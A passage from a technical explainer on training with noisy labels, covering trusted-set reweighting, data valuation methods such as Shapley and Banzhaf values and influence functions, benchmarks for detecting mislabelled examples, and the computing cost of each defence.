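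Researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance whether the weight should rise or fall with the loss. As the loss increased, the learned weight rose when some classes were rare and the labels were correct, but fell when there was 40% random label noise. On Clothing1M, it rose and then fell as the loss increased, which Shu and colleagues interpret as favouring informative, difficult examples while suppressing wrong labels.

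With 40% random label noise on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 trusted images, Meta-Weight-Net reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for Ren and colleagues' algorithm and 51.1% for ordinary training. On Clothing1M, it reached 73.7% with 7,000 trusted images, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training.

Meta-Weight-Net was less successful when 40% of the labels in each class went to two other classes. On CIFAR-100 it reached 58.6%, while GLC, a form of loss correction that estimates the transition matrix from trusted data, reached 62.2%. Unlike a function of the loss, a transition matrix can represent which classes annotators confuse. At a predicted probability of 50%, the two newsletters in the example both have a loss of 0.69, so Meta-Weight-Net must give them the same weight. It can weight them differently only after the model has begun to learn which label is right.

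*Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness* (Ding, Shu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to robust losses. Losses such as generalised cross-entropy normally use one setting for all examples, which weakens the effect of correct labels as well as that of wrong ones. The paper's method trains a small network to choose the setting for each example.

### When the trusted set has the same errors

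Ren and colleagues assume that the trusted labels are correct, and their algorithm has no way to check this. If the same annotators label the trusted set under the same instructions, they may well repeat their systematic errors. In the example, changing a single trusted label reverses the weights:

| Newsletter in the trusted set | Average trusted gradient | Weight of the correctly labelled newsletter | Weight of the mislabelled newsletter |
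|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "legitimate" | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Labelled "spam" | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| None, only the scam | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 |

If the trusted label is wrong, the filter trains only on the mislabelled newsletter, and its predicted probability that a newsletter is spam rises to 55%. Ordinary training would have left it at 50%, so reweighting makes the model worse in this case.

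In a larger trusted set, the result depends on how many newsletters have the wrong label. Training newsletters labelled "spam" gain weight when the filter's predicted probability of spam is below the share of trusted newsletters with that label, and those labelled "legitimate" gain weight when it is above, so training moves the prediction towards that share. If 10% of the trusted newsletters have a wrong label by chance, the filter still classifies newsletters correctly. If annotators marked 80% of them as spam, as in the training data, the prediction moves towards 80%, which is also what the filter would learn by ignoring the noise. Meta-Weight-Net compares the same gradients, so it has the same weakness.

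Reweighting fails differently if the trusted set contains no newsletters. In the example, both newsletters get zero weight, so the filter learns nothing about them. In a real network, newsletters share some features with other emails. If they resemble advertising spam, the trusted spam emails could even cause newsletters labelled "spam" to get more weight.

*Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (2024) notes that these methods are limited in realistic settings because they need a clean trusted set. It describes an alternative, Fast Sample Reweighting, which replaces the trusted set with generated "pseudo-clean" data. But if a model selects this data from the noisy examples, it will probably keep the systematic errors, since these are the wrong labels that look most reliable.

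### Weights lose their effect in large networks

Even correct weights may make little difference if training continues long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and measured the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs. Early in training, the weights had a strong effect on this share. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship between the weights and the share.

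This is because a large network can fit every training example. A small model must make some mistakes, and the example weights determine which ones it avoids. If a network can bring all the losses close to zero, it doesn't have to fit some examples at the expense of others.

Cross-entropy adds to the problem. Once the score for the recorded label exceeds the other scores by a large margin *m*, the loss is roughly *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>. A weight of 0.01 then has the same effect on the loss as adding 4.6 to the margin, because *e*<sup>−4.6</sup> is about 0.01. The margins keep growing as training continues, so this fixed difference matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this effect.

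Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the labels in each class, and the class weights still had little effect. These weights depended on the class and not on whether a label was wrong, so the experiment does not directly test the defences above. The explanation still applies, because a small positive weight reduces a mislabelled example's effect on each step, but a network that trains for long enough can memorise the label anyway.

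Several changes to training preserve some of the effect:

- Early stopping ends training while the weights still matter. This may happen without any special effort. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, while people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.
- L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, stops the margins from growing without limit. The effect of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which makes it hard to choose either one.
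- Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons that Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.
- Removing some examples of a class changed the predictions even after long training, although lowering their weights did not.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights. The paper proves that linear models and very wide networks trained with squared error make nearly the same predictions after training with or without reweighting, as long as every weight settles at a positive value.

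The linear case shows why. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the model's parameters, and the weights change only the multiples. If the model has more parameters than there are examples, and no input is a combination of the others, only one such sum fits all the labels. Training therefore leads to the same solution for any choice of positive weights, although the steps along the way differ.

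Zhai and colleagues also show that L2 regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. This may be acceptable with noisy labels, since a model that fits every label has also fitted the wrong ones. They were studying test data that differs from the training data, where a worse fit is a real drawback. They acknowledge that their proofs do not cover early stopping, which helps on some easy tasks, but they cite real-world benchmarks where reweighting with early stopping still did not clearly beat ordinary training.

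### Changing the loss or reaching zero weight

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame cross-entropy rather than the size of the network. They use losses that fall more slowly at large margins, such as 1/*m*. With 1/*m*, a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as multiplying the margin by 100, however large the margin grows. In their experiments on unbalanced classes and groups, such a loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy, but they did not test it on wrong labels. A network trained this way can still fit every recorded label, so with label noise the new loss would reduce the influence of memorised errors without preventing memorisation.

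Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a reply that applies directly to wrong labels. Zhai and colleagues assume that all weights stay above zero, but weights learned from a trusted set can reach exactly zero, and an example with zero weight has no effect however long training lasts. Zhang and colleagues analyse a version of the algorithm in which each example's weight starts at ½ and carries over from one step to the next. For very wide networks, they prove that training goes through three phases:

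1. The weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1, and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0.
2. The weights of mislabelled examples stay at 0 while the model learns to fit the trusted set.
3. Once the trusted loss is close to zero, the weights no longer reliably separate correct from wrong labels.

The third phase follows from the dot product. As the spam filter's predicted probability that the trusted newsletter is legitimate approaches 1, the newsletter's gradient shrinks towards zero, and so does its dot product with every training example. Small approximation errors then determine how the example weights change. In a test on handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled examples drifted slightly above zero late in training, which can let the model memorise them. Stopping training or freezing the example weights when the loss on the trusted examples levels off could prevent this.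 However, Ren and colleagues found that their algorithm needed no early stopping, and its accuracy stayed stable until the end of their runs.

The proof assumes that the trusted labels are correct and that the classes are well separated, so that examples affect the network in similar ways if they share a class and in opposite ways if they don't. Zhang and colleagues show that a weaker condition can suffice, but it could still be violated by newsletters that look more like spam than like other legitimate mail, which are also the emails annotators are most likely to mislabel.

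Zhang and colleagues propose a method that requires less computation. It compares each example's features with those of the trusted examples in each class, and gives more weight to examples whose recorded label matches the class they most resemble. Because the comparison does not use the loss on the trusted examples, it does not weaken when that loss reaches zero.

With 2,000 trusted images and 40% class-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, the method reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for FINE, the best of the other methods tested. With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 87.0%, compared with 87.3% for FINE. FINE is a filter that does not use a trusted set, so part of the gain on CIFAR-100 may come from the 2,000 clean labels rather than from how the method uses them. On Clothing1M, the method reached 74.2%, about half a point more than Shu and colleagues reported for Meta-Weight-Net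 in 2019.

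## Scoring each example by its effect on the model

Data valuation gives each training example one number for how much it helps or harms the trained model, whereas the weights in the previous section change from batch to batch and belong to a single training run. People use these values to find wrong labels, to decide which examples to keep or buy, and to divide payments among the data's suppliers.

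### Semivalues

A valuation starts with a utility function *U*(*S*), which measures how good a model is after training on a subset *S* of the data. The usual choice is accuracy on a separate validation set, ideally a trusted set. When example *i* joins *S*, the utility changes by *U*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *U*(*S*), the example's marginal contribution to *S*. A semivalue is a weighted average of these contributions over all subsets without *i*:

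ψ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> *w*<sub>|*S*|</sub> · [*U*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *U*(*S*)]

The weights depend only on the size of the subset, are never negative, and add up to 1 over all the subsets. With *n* examples, three common methods use these weights, where C(*n* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* of the other examples:

| Method | Weight of a subset with *k* examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
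| Leave-one-out | 1 if *k* = *n* − 1, otherwise 0 | Only the effect of removing *i* from the full dataset counts |
| Shapley | 1/(*n* · C(*n* − 1, *k*)) | Each subset size has the same total weight |
| Banzhaf | 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> | Each subset has the same weight |

Suppose A and B are correctly labelled examples and C is mislabelled. A model's accuracy is 0.50 with no training data, 0.70 with A or B alone, 0.40 with C alone, 0.80 with A and B, 0.60 with C and one other, and 0.75 with all three. The Shapley value is also the average contribution over all orders in which the examples could arrive, which makes it easy to work out by hand:

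| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| B, C, A | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| C, B, A | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.167 | 0.167 | −0.083 |

The three values add up to 0.25, the total gain in accuracy from 0.50 to 0.75. The Shapley value is the only semivalue whose values always add up to the total gain, which is why it appeals to people who want to divide a payment. Leave-one-out gives 0.15, 0.15 and −0.05, and Banzhaf gives 0.163, 0.163 and −0.088.

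All three methods rank C last here, but their results differ when examples are redundant. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, copied every example in a small dataset. All the leave-one-out values fell to zero, because a copy could replace any example that was removed, while most of the non-zero Shapley and Banzhaf values remained non-zero. In another test they added a cluster of randomly labelled examples far from the rest. The added examples got Banzhaf values of zero, but more than 25% of the total Shapley value shifted to them from the original examples. This happened because Shapley gives weight to very small subsets, in which even a distant example can decide a prediction. Banzhaf gives such subsets almost no weight, since over 99% of the subsets of 1,000 examples contain between 450 and 550 examples.

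### Sampled orderings

An exact calculation needs a trained model for every subset, and 1,000 examples have about 10<sup>301</sup> subsets. The standard approximation adds the examples one at a time in a random order, retrains the model after each addition and records the change in utility. Each random order therefore gives one marginal contribution for every example. A common shortcut stops adding examples once accuracy is close to that of a model trained on the full dataset, and counts the remaining contributions as zero.

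The values themselves get smaller as the data grows, so the sampling error must shrink with them. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, worked out how fast this happens when many owners pool their data. They assume that the owners' datasets are independent draws from one population and that utility changes smoothly with the mix of data. Adding a dataset to *k* others then changes the utility by an amount roughly proportional to 1/*k*. Averaging over all values of *k* gives a Shapley value proportional to

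(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*I* − 1)) / *I*

for *I* owners, or roughly (log *I*)/*I*. Going from 1,000 owners to 100,000 makes the value of the same dataset about 62 times smaller. Sampled orderings still give a good relative estimate if the number of orders grows enough to keep the error well below this scale.

### A closed form for nearest neighbours

A *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier predicts a label from the *k* training examples most similar to the new one. It needs no training, and its Shapley values have an exact formula. Let the utility for one validation example be the number of its *k* nearest neighbours in *S* that have the right label, divided by *k*. Sort the training examples from nearest to farthest, and let *c<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if the *j*-th has the same label as the validation example and 0 otherwise. If there are at least *k* training examples, the values follow from the farthest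 one inwards:

*s<sub>n</sub>* = *c<sub>n</sub>*/*n*

*s<sub>j</sub>* = *s*<sub>*j*+1</sub> + ((*c<sub>j</sub>* − *c*<sub>*j*+1</sub>)/*k*) · (min(*k*, *j*)/*j*)

With *k* = 1 and three training examples, suppose the nearest has the wrong label and the other two have the right one. The farthest and middle examples each get 1/3, and the nearest gets 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. A training example's final value is the average of its values over all validation examples.

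Sorting takes most of the computing time. *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs, 2025) gives the total time as proportional to *N* log *N* for *N* training examples, which makes the method practical for large datasets. For images or text, researchers usually apply it to features from a pretrained network. The values then describe a nearest-neighbour classifier, and they are a good guide to another model only if both models respond to the data in similar ways.

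### Out-of-bag scoring

Data-OOB trains many models, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the examples. The method scores each example using only the models that did not train on it. The score is the share of those models that predict the recorded label, or the average probability they give that label.

This requires no validation set, but the score measures how well other examples predict the label, much as confident learning does, rather than the example's effect on the model. It is therefore not a semivalue. A correct but redundant example gets a high score even though removing it would not change the model.

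### Scores from gradients

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Let *g<sub>i</sub>* be the gradient of the example's loss in the trained model, and *g*<sub>val</sub> the average gradient of the validation examples. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which shows how quickly the gradients change as the model's parameters move. Removing example *i* shifts the best parameters by about *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g<sub>i</sub>*/*n*, so the validation loss changes by about

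(1/*n*) · *g*<sub>val</sub> · *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g<sub>i</sub>*

If the result is positive, removing the example would raise the loss, so the example is helpful.

Suppose a model with one parameter predicts the average of 1, 2 and 9, which is 4. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the number 9 is 4 − 9 = −5 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will shift the average by −5/3, or about −1.7. The actual average without the 9 is 1.5, a shift of −2.5. With *n* numbers, the estimate is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the actual shift, so the error is small in a large dataset.

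Neural networks cause more serious problems. Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues (2024) point out in *LossVal* that influence functions rely on a convex loss, which has a single lowest point, but the loss of a neural network is not convex. The number of entries in the Hessian is also the square of the number of parameters, so for large models it has to be approximated too.

TracIn avoids the Hessian by tracking training steps. A step on example *i* with step size α moves the parameters by −α*g<sub>i</sub>*, which lowers the validation loss by about α(*g<sub>i</sub>* · *g*<sub>val</sub>). TracIn adds up these amounts over copies of the model saved during training. Ren and colleagues use the same dot product to set weights. In the spam filter example from the previous section, with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives 0.05 for the correctly labelled newsletter and −0.05 for the mislabelled one.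 Early copies are important because an example's gradient is almost zero once the model has memorised its label.

In-Run Data Shapley estimates Shapley values from a single training run. It treats each training step as a game in which the examples in the batch are the players and the drop in validation loss is the utility. To a first approximation, the drop is the sum of the examples' separate effects, so each example's Shapley value is its own effect, and the method again adds up α(*g<sub>i</sub>* · *g*<sub>val</sub>) over the steps. A more precise version includes interactions between pairs of examples. The resulting values are specific to that run, whereas ordinary Data Shapley averages over models trained on different subsets.

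### Gradient scores in language models

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, compared influence functions and TracIn with Data Shapley for fine-tuning language models. They used BERT on film reviews and paraphrases, and Llama-2-7B on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They computed the Shapley values with a faster substitute for retraining. For each method, they trained a model on the highest-scoring examples and measured its accuracy. On some of the tasks, Data Shapley did better than several methods that ignore interactions between examples, including influence functions.

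This evidence is indirect, because a method could estimate the effect of removing each example perfectly and still select a poor training set, such as one full of near-duplicates. The comparison also left out In-Run Data Shapley, and Llama-2-7B is small by current standards.

*For-Value* (2025), which values fine-tuning data without computing gradients, has a more direct test on wrong labels. It randomly swaps half of the "cat" and "dog" labels in a task where a vision-language model identifies the animal in a picture. At that rate the training labels contain no information about the animals, so the scores must draw on the 200 validation images or on what the model learned in pretraining. A pretrained model can usually tell cats from dogs, which makes the test easier than one on an unfamiliar task. Whether gradient scores are reliable in the largest language models therefore remains open.

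### Benchmarks for finding wrong labels

*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven valuation methods on nine datasets of tables, text and images. The researchers took 1,000 training examples from each dataset, flipped 5% to 20% of the labels at random, and used a clustering algorithm to split each method's values into a high and a low group. The F1 score measured how well the low group matched the examples with flipped labels.

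Data-OOB was clearly the best on most datasets. On one of them, with 20% of labels flipped, it reached an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for nearest-neighbour Shapley and 0.29 for random values. Data Shapley did moderately well, while leave-one-out, Banzhaf and influence functions were close to random. However, the influence scores in this benchmark came from models retrained on random subsets rather than from the gradient formula, so the result is only weak evidence about gradient-based influence.

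The ranking of the methods changed with the task. LAVA, which compares the distributions of the training and validation data, was close to random at finding wrong labels but the best at finding examples with corrupted features. Data-OOB was no better than random at finding the examples whose removal would hurt the model most, as expected, since its score ignores redundancy.

Wibiral and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a small neural network in place of logistic regression. Their method, LossVal, gives each example a weight that training adjusts together with the model. The table shows average F1 scores over six classification datasets:

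| Method | Wrong labels | Corrupted features |
|---|---|---|
| LossVal, 30 passes | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Data-OOB | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Data Shapley | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| LAVA | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Data-OOB no longer performed best. Wibiral and colleagues found that it worked better with logistic regression than with their network, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of method.

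LossVal multiplies a weighted loss by a measure of the distance between the training and validation features. Without the distance, the F1 for finding wrong labels was 0.55, so the distance does not help find them. The weighted loss alone is close to the small-loss rule, because its derivative with respect to an example's weight is that example's loss. With plain gradient descent, each weight therefore falls in proportion to the example's total loss over training.

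Newer comparisons have no overall winner either. *KAIROS* (2025) tests a new method against LAVA, Data-OOB and others, and LAVA was slightly better at the early detection of one type of maliciously altered image. Zhang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in twelve datasets and had each method select the 5% of examples with the lowest values. This table shows the F1 scores for four of the datasets:

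| Method | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Fraud | Clicks on adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley, soft | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Influence functions | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley, hard | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Nearest-neighbour Banzhaf, hard | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

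The soft version uses the formula above. The hard version counts only whether the final prediction is right. Influence functions, computed here from gradients, did far better than in OpenDataVal. No method did much better than chance on the advert data.

### Values under systematic error

These benchmarks flip labels at random, but the definitions show how valuation should behave when errors follow a pattern.

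Suppose the training data contains five legitimate newsletters, and annotators have marked four of them as spam. Models trained on such data predict "spam" for newsletters, so Data-OOB gives the four wrong labels high scores and the correct one a low score. Nearest-neighbour Shapley can give the wrong labels the lowest values even though they are in the majority. Suppose *k* = 1 and the validation set consists of correctly labelled newsletters, each equally likely to be closest to any of the five. A subset of *m* training newsletters then has a utility of 1/*m* if it includes the correctly labelled one, and 0 otherwise. The correctly labelled newsletter gets a value of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5 = 0.46, and each mislabelled one gets −0.06. This only works if the validation set contains newsletters and does not share the annotators' mistake, as with the trusted sets used for reweighting.

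*CAVA* (2026) reports an experiment in which Data-OOB fails in this way. The experiment uses complementary labels, each naming a class that the image does *not* belong to, so a label is wrong if it names the true class. With ten classes and a noise rate of 15%, a picture of a cat is labelled "not a cat" 15% of the time and "not a dog" only about 9%. The wrong label is therefore the most predictable one, and both Data-OOB and the small-loss rule rank wrong labels as the most valuable data. The reversal begins at a noise rate of 10%, where the wrong label becomes as common as each of the correct ones.

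### Arbitrary choices in the utility function

The Shapley value is unique only for a given utility function. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, examine choices of utility function that leave the final model unchanged but alter the values.

Shapley values depend partly on how the analyst treats very small subsets. Nobody would deploy a model trained on a single example, so an analyst could reasonably count it as untrained. In the example above, setting the accuracy with A, B or C alone to 0.50 lowers the Shapley values of A and B from 0.167 to 0.117 each and raises the value of C from −0.083 to +0.017. C, the mislabelled example, then appears helpful, though it still ranks last. The OpenDataVal software has a setting of this kind, which by default ignores subsets with fewer than five examples.

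The analyst also has to choose the scale of the performance measure. Mean squared error and its square root always rank two models in the same order, but they give different averages and so different values. In classification, the analyst must also decide how serious a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

Diehl and Wilson measured the effect on medical, social and other data. They expressed each example's share of the total value as a multiple of the average share. In a credit dataset, changing the minimum subset size, up to a tenth of the data, moved the median example's share by about five times the average share, and some examples' shares by 15 times. When the lowest-valued tenth of examples were marked for removal, 2% to 5% of all examples were marked under one measure but not another.

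An analyst can also use this freedom to favour someone. Suppose the utility is the true positive rate minus *r* times the false positive rate, where any *r* between 1 and 1.5 is defensible. Semivalues are linear in the utility, so a group's total value changes linearly with *r* and is highest at one end of the range. The analyst can value the data once for each of the two rates, using the same trained models, and then pick the end that gives the favoured group the higher value. Diehl and Wilson give similar procedures for how small subsets are treated.

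Some methods depend less on the choice of performance measure. Banzhaf values hardly change with how the measure treats small subsets. Leave-one-out ignores small subsets, and its ranking stays the same under any change of scale that preserves the order of the models, but it undervalues examples that have duplicates. An analyst can repeat the valuation with several defensible measures and act only on results that hold for all of them. The choice of measure matters less for finding wrong labels than for setting payments, because experts can check the suspect labels and an arbitrary ranking only wastes some of their effort.

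### Dependence on the validation set

The values also depend on the validation set. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the features of validation examples, as someone might do to protect privacy, but left the labels unchanged. They computed nearest-neighbour Shapley values with *k* = 5 on synthetic data and six real datasets. As the noise increased, the values moved closer to zero and fewer were positive.

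The noise changes which training examples are closest to each validation example. Near the boundary between two classes, the new neighbours often have a different label, so positive and negative contributions cancel out and the values bunch together. Far from the boundary, the new neighbours mostly have the same label, but credit goes to different examples, and this shift accounts for most of the loss of positive values.

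Because the two kinds of validation example respond differently, the values don't all shrink by the same factor, and their ranking can change. Uniform shrinkage would affect only payments or a fixed cut-off. Shen and colleagues propose rescaling the contributions from each kind and then shifting the values until the right share is positive. This correction brings the distribution close to the original one, but its targets come from values computed on the clean validation set, which anyone who has it could use directly.

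### When selection by value is no better than chance

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, ask whether the examples with the highest Shapley values make the best training set. They prove that, without assumptions about the utility function, no rule that uses only these values can compare two subsets more reliably than random guessing. For any list of values and any two subsets, one utility function that produces those values scores the first subset higher, and another scores the second higher.

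Their example has three data suppliers and a validation set with equal parts from three sources:

| | Supplier 1 has | Supplier 2 has | Supplier 3 has | Accuracy with 1 and 2 | Accuracy with 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | Source X | Source Y | Source Z | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Second world | X and Y | X and Y | Z | 2/3 | 1 |

Every supplier has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both worlds. In the second world, a buyer who can afford two suppliers should choose the third supplier and one of the others, but the buyer cannot tell this from the values. The proof also covers leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

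Selecting examples by Shapley value works better when some labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that it gives the best subset if replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the utility, and if the buyer keeps exactly as many examples as there are clean ones. In their tests with logistic regression, subsets of the highest-valued examples were about as good as random ones on clean data. With many flipped labels, they matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. The condition on utility also explains why C still ranks last in the small example when its value becomes positive. Keeping the two highest-valued examples gives the right subset, but removing only those with negative values would keep C.

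The condition is less likely to hold for rare examples. If the validation set has nothing similar to a correctly labelled picture of a rare breed, the picture adds little or nothing to the measured accuracy. Replacing a harmless mislabelled example with that picture could then, by chance, slightly lower the utility.

### The defenders' reply

Tian and colleagues answer that the impossibility proof allows any utility function, while real ones come from training models and have more structure. They attribute the failures to giving each training example a single value, even though it may help with some validation examples and not others. They argue that most training examples are consistently helpful or consistently harmful for a single validation example. The sum of a subset's Shapley values then predicts fairly well whether a model trained on it will get that validation example right.

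Their method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for each validation example, at almost no extra cost, since the same trained models supply all of them. It then builds the training set one example at a time to maximise

−Σ<sub>*v*</sub> exp(−λ · *s<sub>v</sub>*)

where *s<sub>v</sub>* is the sum of the selected examples' values for validation example *v*, and λ is a setting. The exponential gives diminishing returns, so further help with something the model already gets right counts for little.

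In the second world above, suppliers 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 for source X, 1/2 for Y and 0 for Z, and supplier 3 has values of 0, 0 and 1. Choosing suppliers 1 and 2 gives sums of 1, 1 and 0, and choosing 1 and 3 gives 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Both pairs total 2, so ordinary Shapley values cannot distinguish them. With λ = 1, NASH scores the first pair at −1.74 and the second at −1.58, so it picks the second, which is the better pair.

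NASH beat Data Shapley and the other methods at every subset size Tian and colleagues tested. When they added wrong labels to the film reviews and paraphrases, Data Shapley improved relative to random selection, as Wang and colleagues' theory predicts, but NASH stayed ahead. The reply is convincing on selection, but it does not address Diehl and Wilson's objection, because the analyst still has to choose a performance measure. It also makes the method rely even more on having the right validation examples.

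### Wrong labels and harmful labels

A wrong label does not always harm the model, which explains much of the disagreement between the benchmarks. Suppose all five nearest neighbours of a validation example have the right label, and one of them is then mislabelled. Under the soft utility, the share of correct neighbours falls from 100% to 80%, so the mislabelled example counts as somewhat harmful. Under the hard utility, nothing changes because the prediction is still right by four votes to one. The example counts as harmful under the hard utility only in subsets where its vote decides the result.

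Zhang and colleagues tested the difference by flipping the labels of the examples with the lowest values and retraining. The soft Shapley values had identified far more of the planted errors than the hard values, but correcting the first few often left accuracy unchanged. Flipping the labels identified by the hard values raised accuracy considerably. Some of those labels were not planted errors. They may have been mistakes in the original data or correct labels of unusual examples. If they were correct, flipping them would improve the score on this test by making the data less accurate.

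The right choice therefore depends on how the values will be used. If experts can check only a few labels and want to improve one model, they should start with the labels that harm it. If other people will train different models on the data, a wrong label that is harmless to the current model may harm theirs, because its effect depends on the model, the neighbouring examples and the validation set.

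## What the defences cost

On the same dataset, the defences described so far need anywhere from no extra computing time to several centuries of it. To compare them, suppose a team has 50,000 labelled images and a classifier that trains in one hour on a single graphics card, making 100 passes through the data. Each pass then takes 36 seconds, roughly 12 for predictions and 24 for gradients. All the times below are measured from the noisy dataset to a finished model.

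### Extra training runs

If ordinary training takes an hour, training with a robust loss also takes an hour, because only the loss formula changes. Forward correction takes two hours if it has to train a first network to estimate the transition matrix.

Training two networks should take about twice as long as training one, and published timings are consistent with this. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) timed four methods on CIFAR-10 using the same graphics card. The paper's own method, ELR, penalises a network for moving away from its earlier predictions, which adds little computation. ELR took 1.1 hours, and ELR+, which trains two networks, took 2.3. Co-teaching+, a successor to Co-teaching, took 4.4 hours, and DivideMix took 5.4. If ELR takes about as long as ordinary training, DivideMix would take about five times as long.

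The second network explains only part of this, since ELR+ has one too. DivideMix also makes more passes through the data. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) used 120 passes through CIFAR-10 for ELR and 200 for DivideMix, and the timings in *SplitNet* (2022) imply about 290 for DivideMix. Other methods are faster. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) reports about one hour of training for its method with plain cross-entropy, and a little over half of DivideMix's time for a version that also uses suspect examples without their labels.

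Five-fold confident learning trains five models on 40,000 images each. Each run takes 48 minutes, so producing the predictions takes four hours, and training the final model takes up to one more. Averaging the logit margin over one ordinary training run and then retraining on the cleaned data takes two hours.

Reweighting with a trusted set takes about three hours, based on the threefold slowdown Ren and colleagues report. Part of the extra time is spent differentiating through the trial step, which requires second-order gradients because the step already contains gradients. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (2021) gives a rough check. Its method needs one backward pass per step and trained 1.49 to 6.64 times faster than methods with several backward passes or training stages.

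### Scoring every example

Valuation by retraining is impractical at this size. Leave-one-out needs 50,000 runs of an hour each, or 5.7 years. Sampled Shapley values need a new model after every added example, and Jiang and colleagues' software samples at least 300 orderings of the data by default, which means training 15 million models. These use half the data on average, so the total is 7.5 million hours, or about 860 years. Even if every ordering stopped after 2,500 examples because accuracy had levelled off, this would take about two years.

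Timings on small datasets can make Shapley values look much cheaper. Wibiral and colleagues used 1,000 training examples and a small network:

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | 0.16 seconds |
| LossVal, 5 passes | 1.8 seconds |
| Data Shapley | 3 minutes 16 seconds |
| Leave-one-out | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Data-OOB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |

Data Shapley was faster than leave-one-out here, probably because the software stops adding training examples in a given order after ten additions that barely change the model's performance. With only 100 validation examples, adding one training example often doesn't change the measured performance, so many orders may have ended early.

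Leave-one-out and Data-OOB each trained about 1,000 models, so an ordinary run took roughly a quarter of a second. On the one-hour job, training 1,000 models would take 42 days. LossVal took about seven times as long as an ordinary run, presumably because of its distance term, which Wibiral and colleagues computed with relatively inefficient code.

Nearest-neighbour Shapley still takes little compute, but only in its soft version. Extrapolating its running time to 50,000 training and 1,000 validation examples gives about two minutes, plus less than a minute to compute the features with a network of similar size. Zhang and colleagues gave several exact methods ten hours to value a training set against a single test example. The hard Shapley methods could not handle 10,000 training examples in that time, while the fastest hard Banzhaf method handled a million.

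Influence estimates take an intermediate amount of computing time. TracIn with ten saved copies of the model needs gradients for every example at each copy, which takes at least six minutes. An influence function also has to account for the Hessian, usually by multiplying it with a vector many times. If 50 such products each take as long as two passes through the data, they add an hour. Including the original training run and a final one on the cleaned data, the total is about three hours.

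### Memory and changes to the code

Most defences need little extra memory on this job. A running average of the predictions for 50,000 images and ten classes takes 2 MB, and 2,048 features per image take 410 MB. A second network doubles the memory for the model. Trial steps need more, because the software must keep each step's intermediate results until it has differentiated through them.

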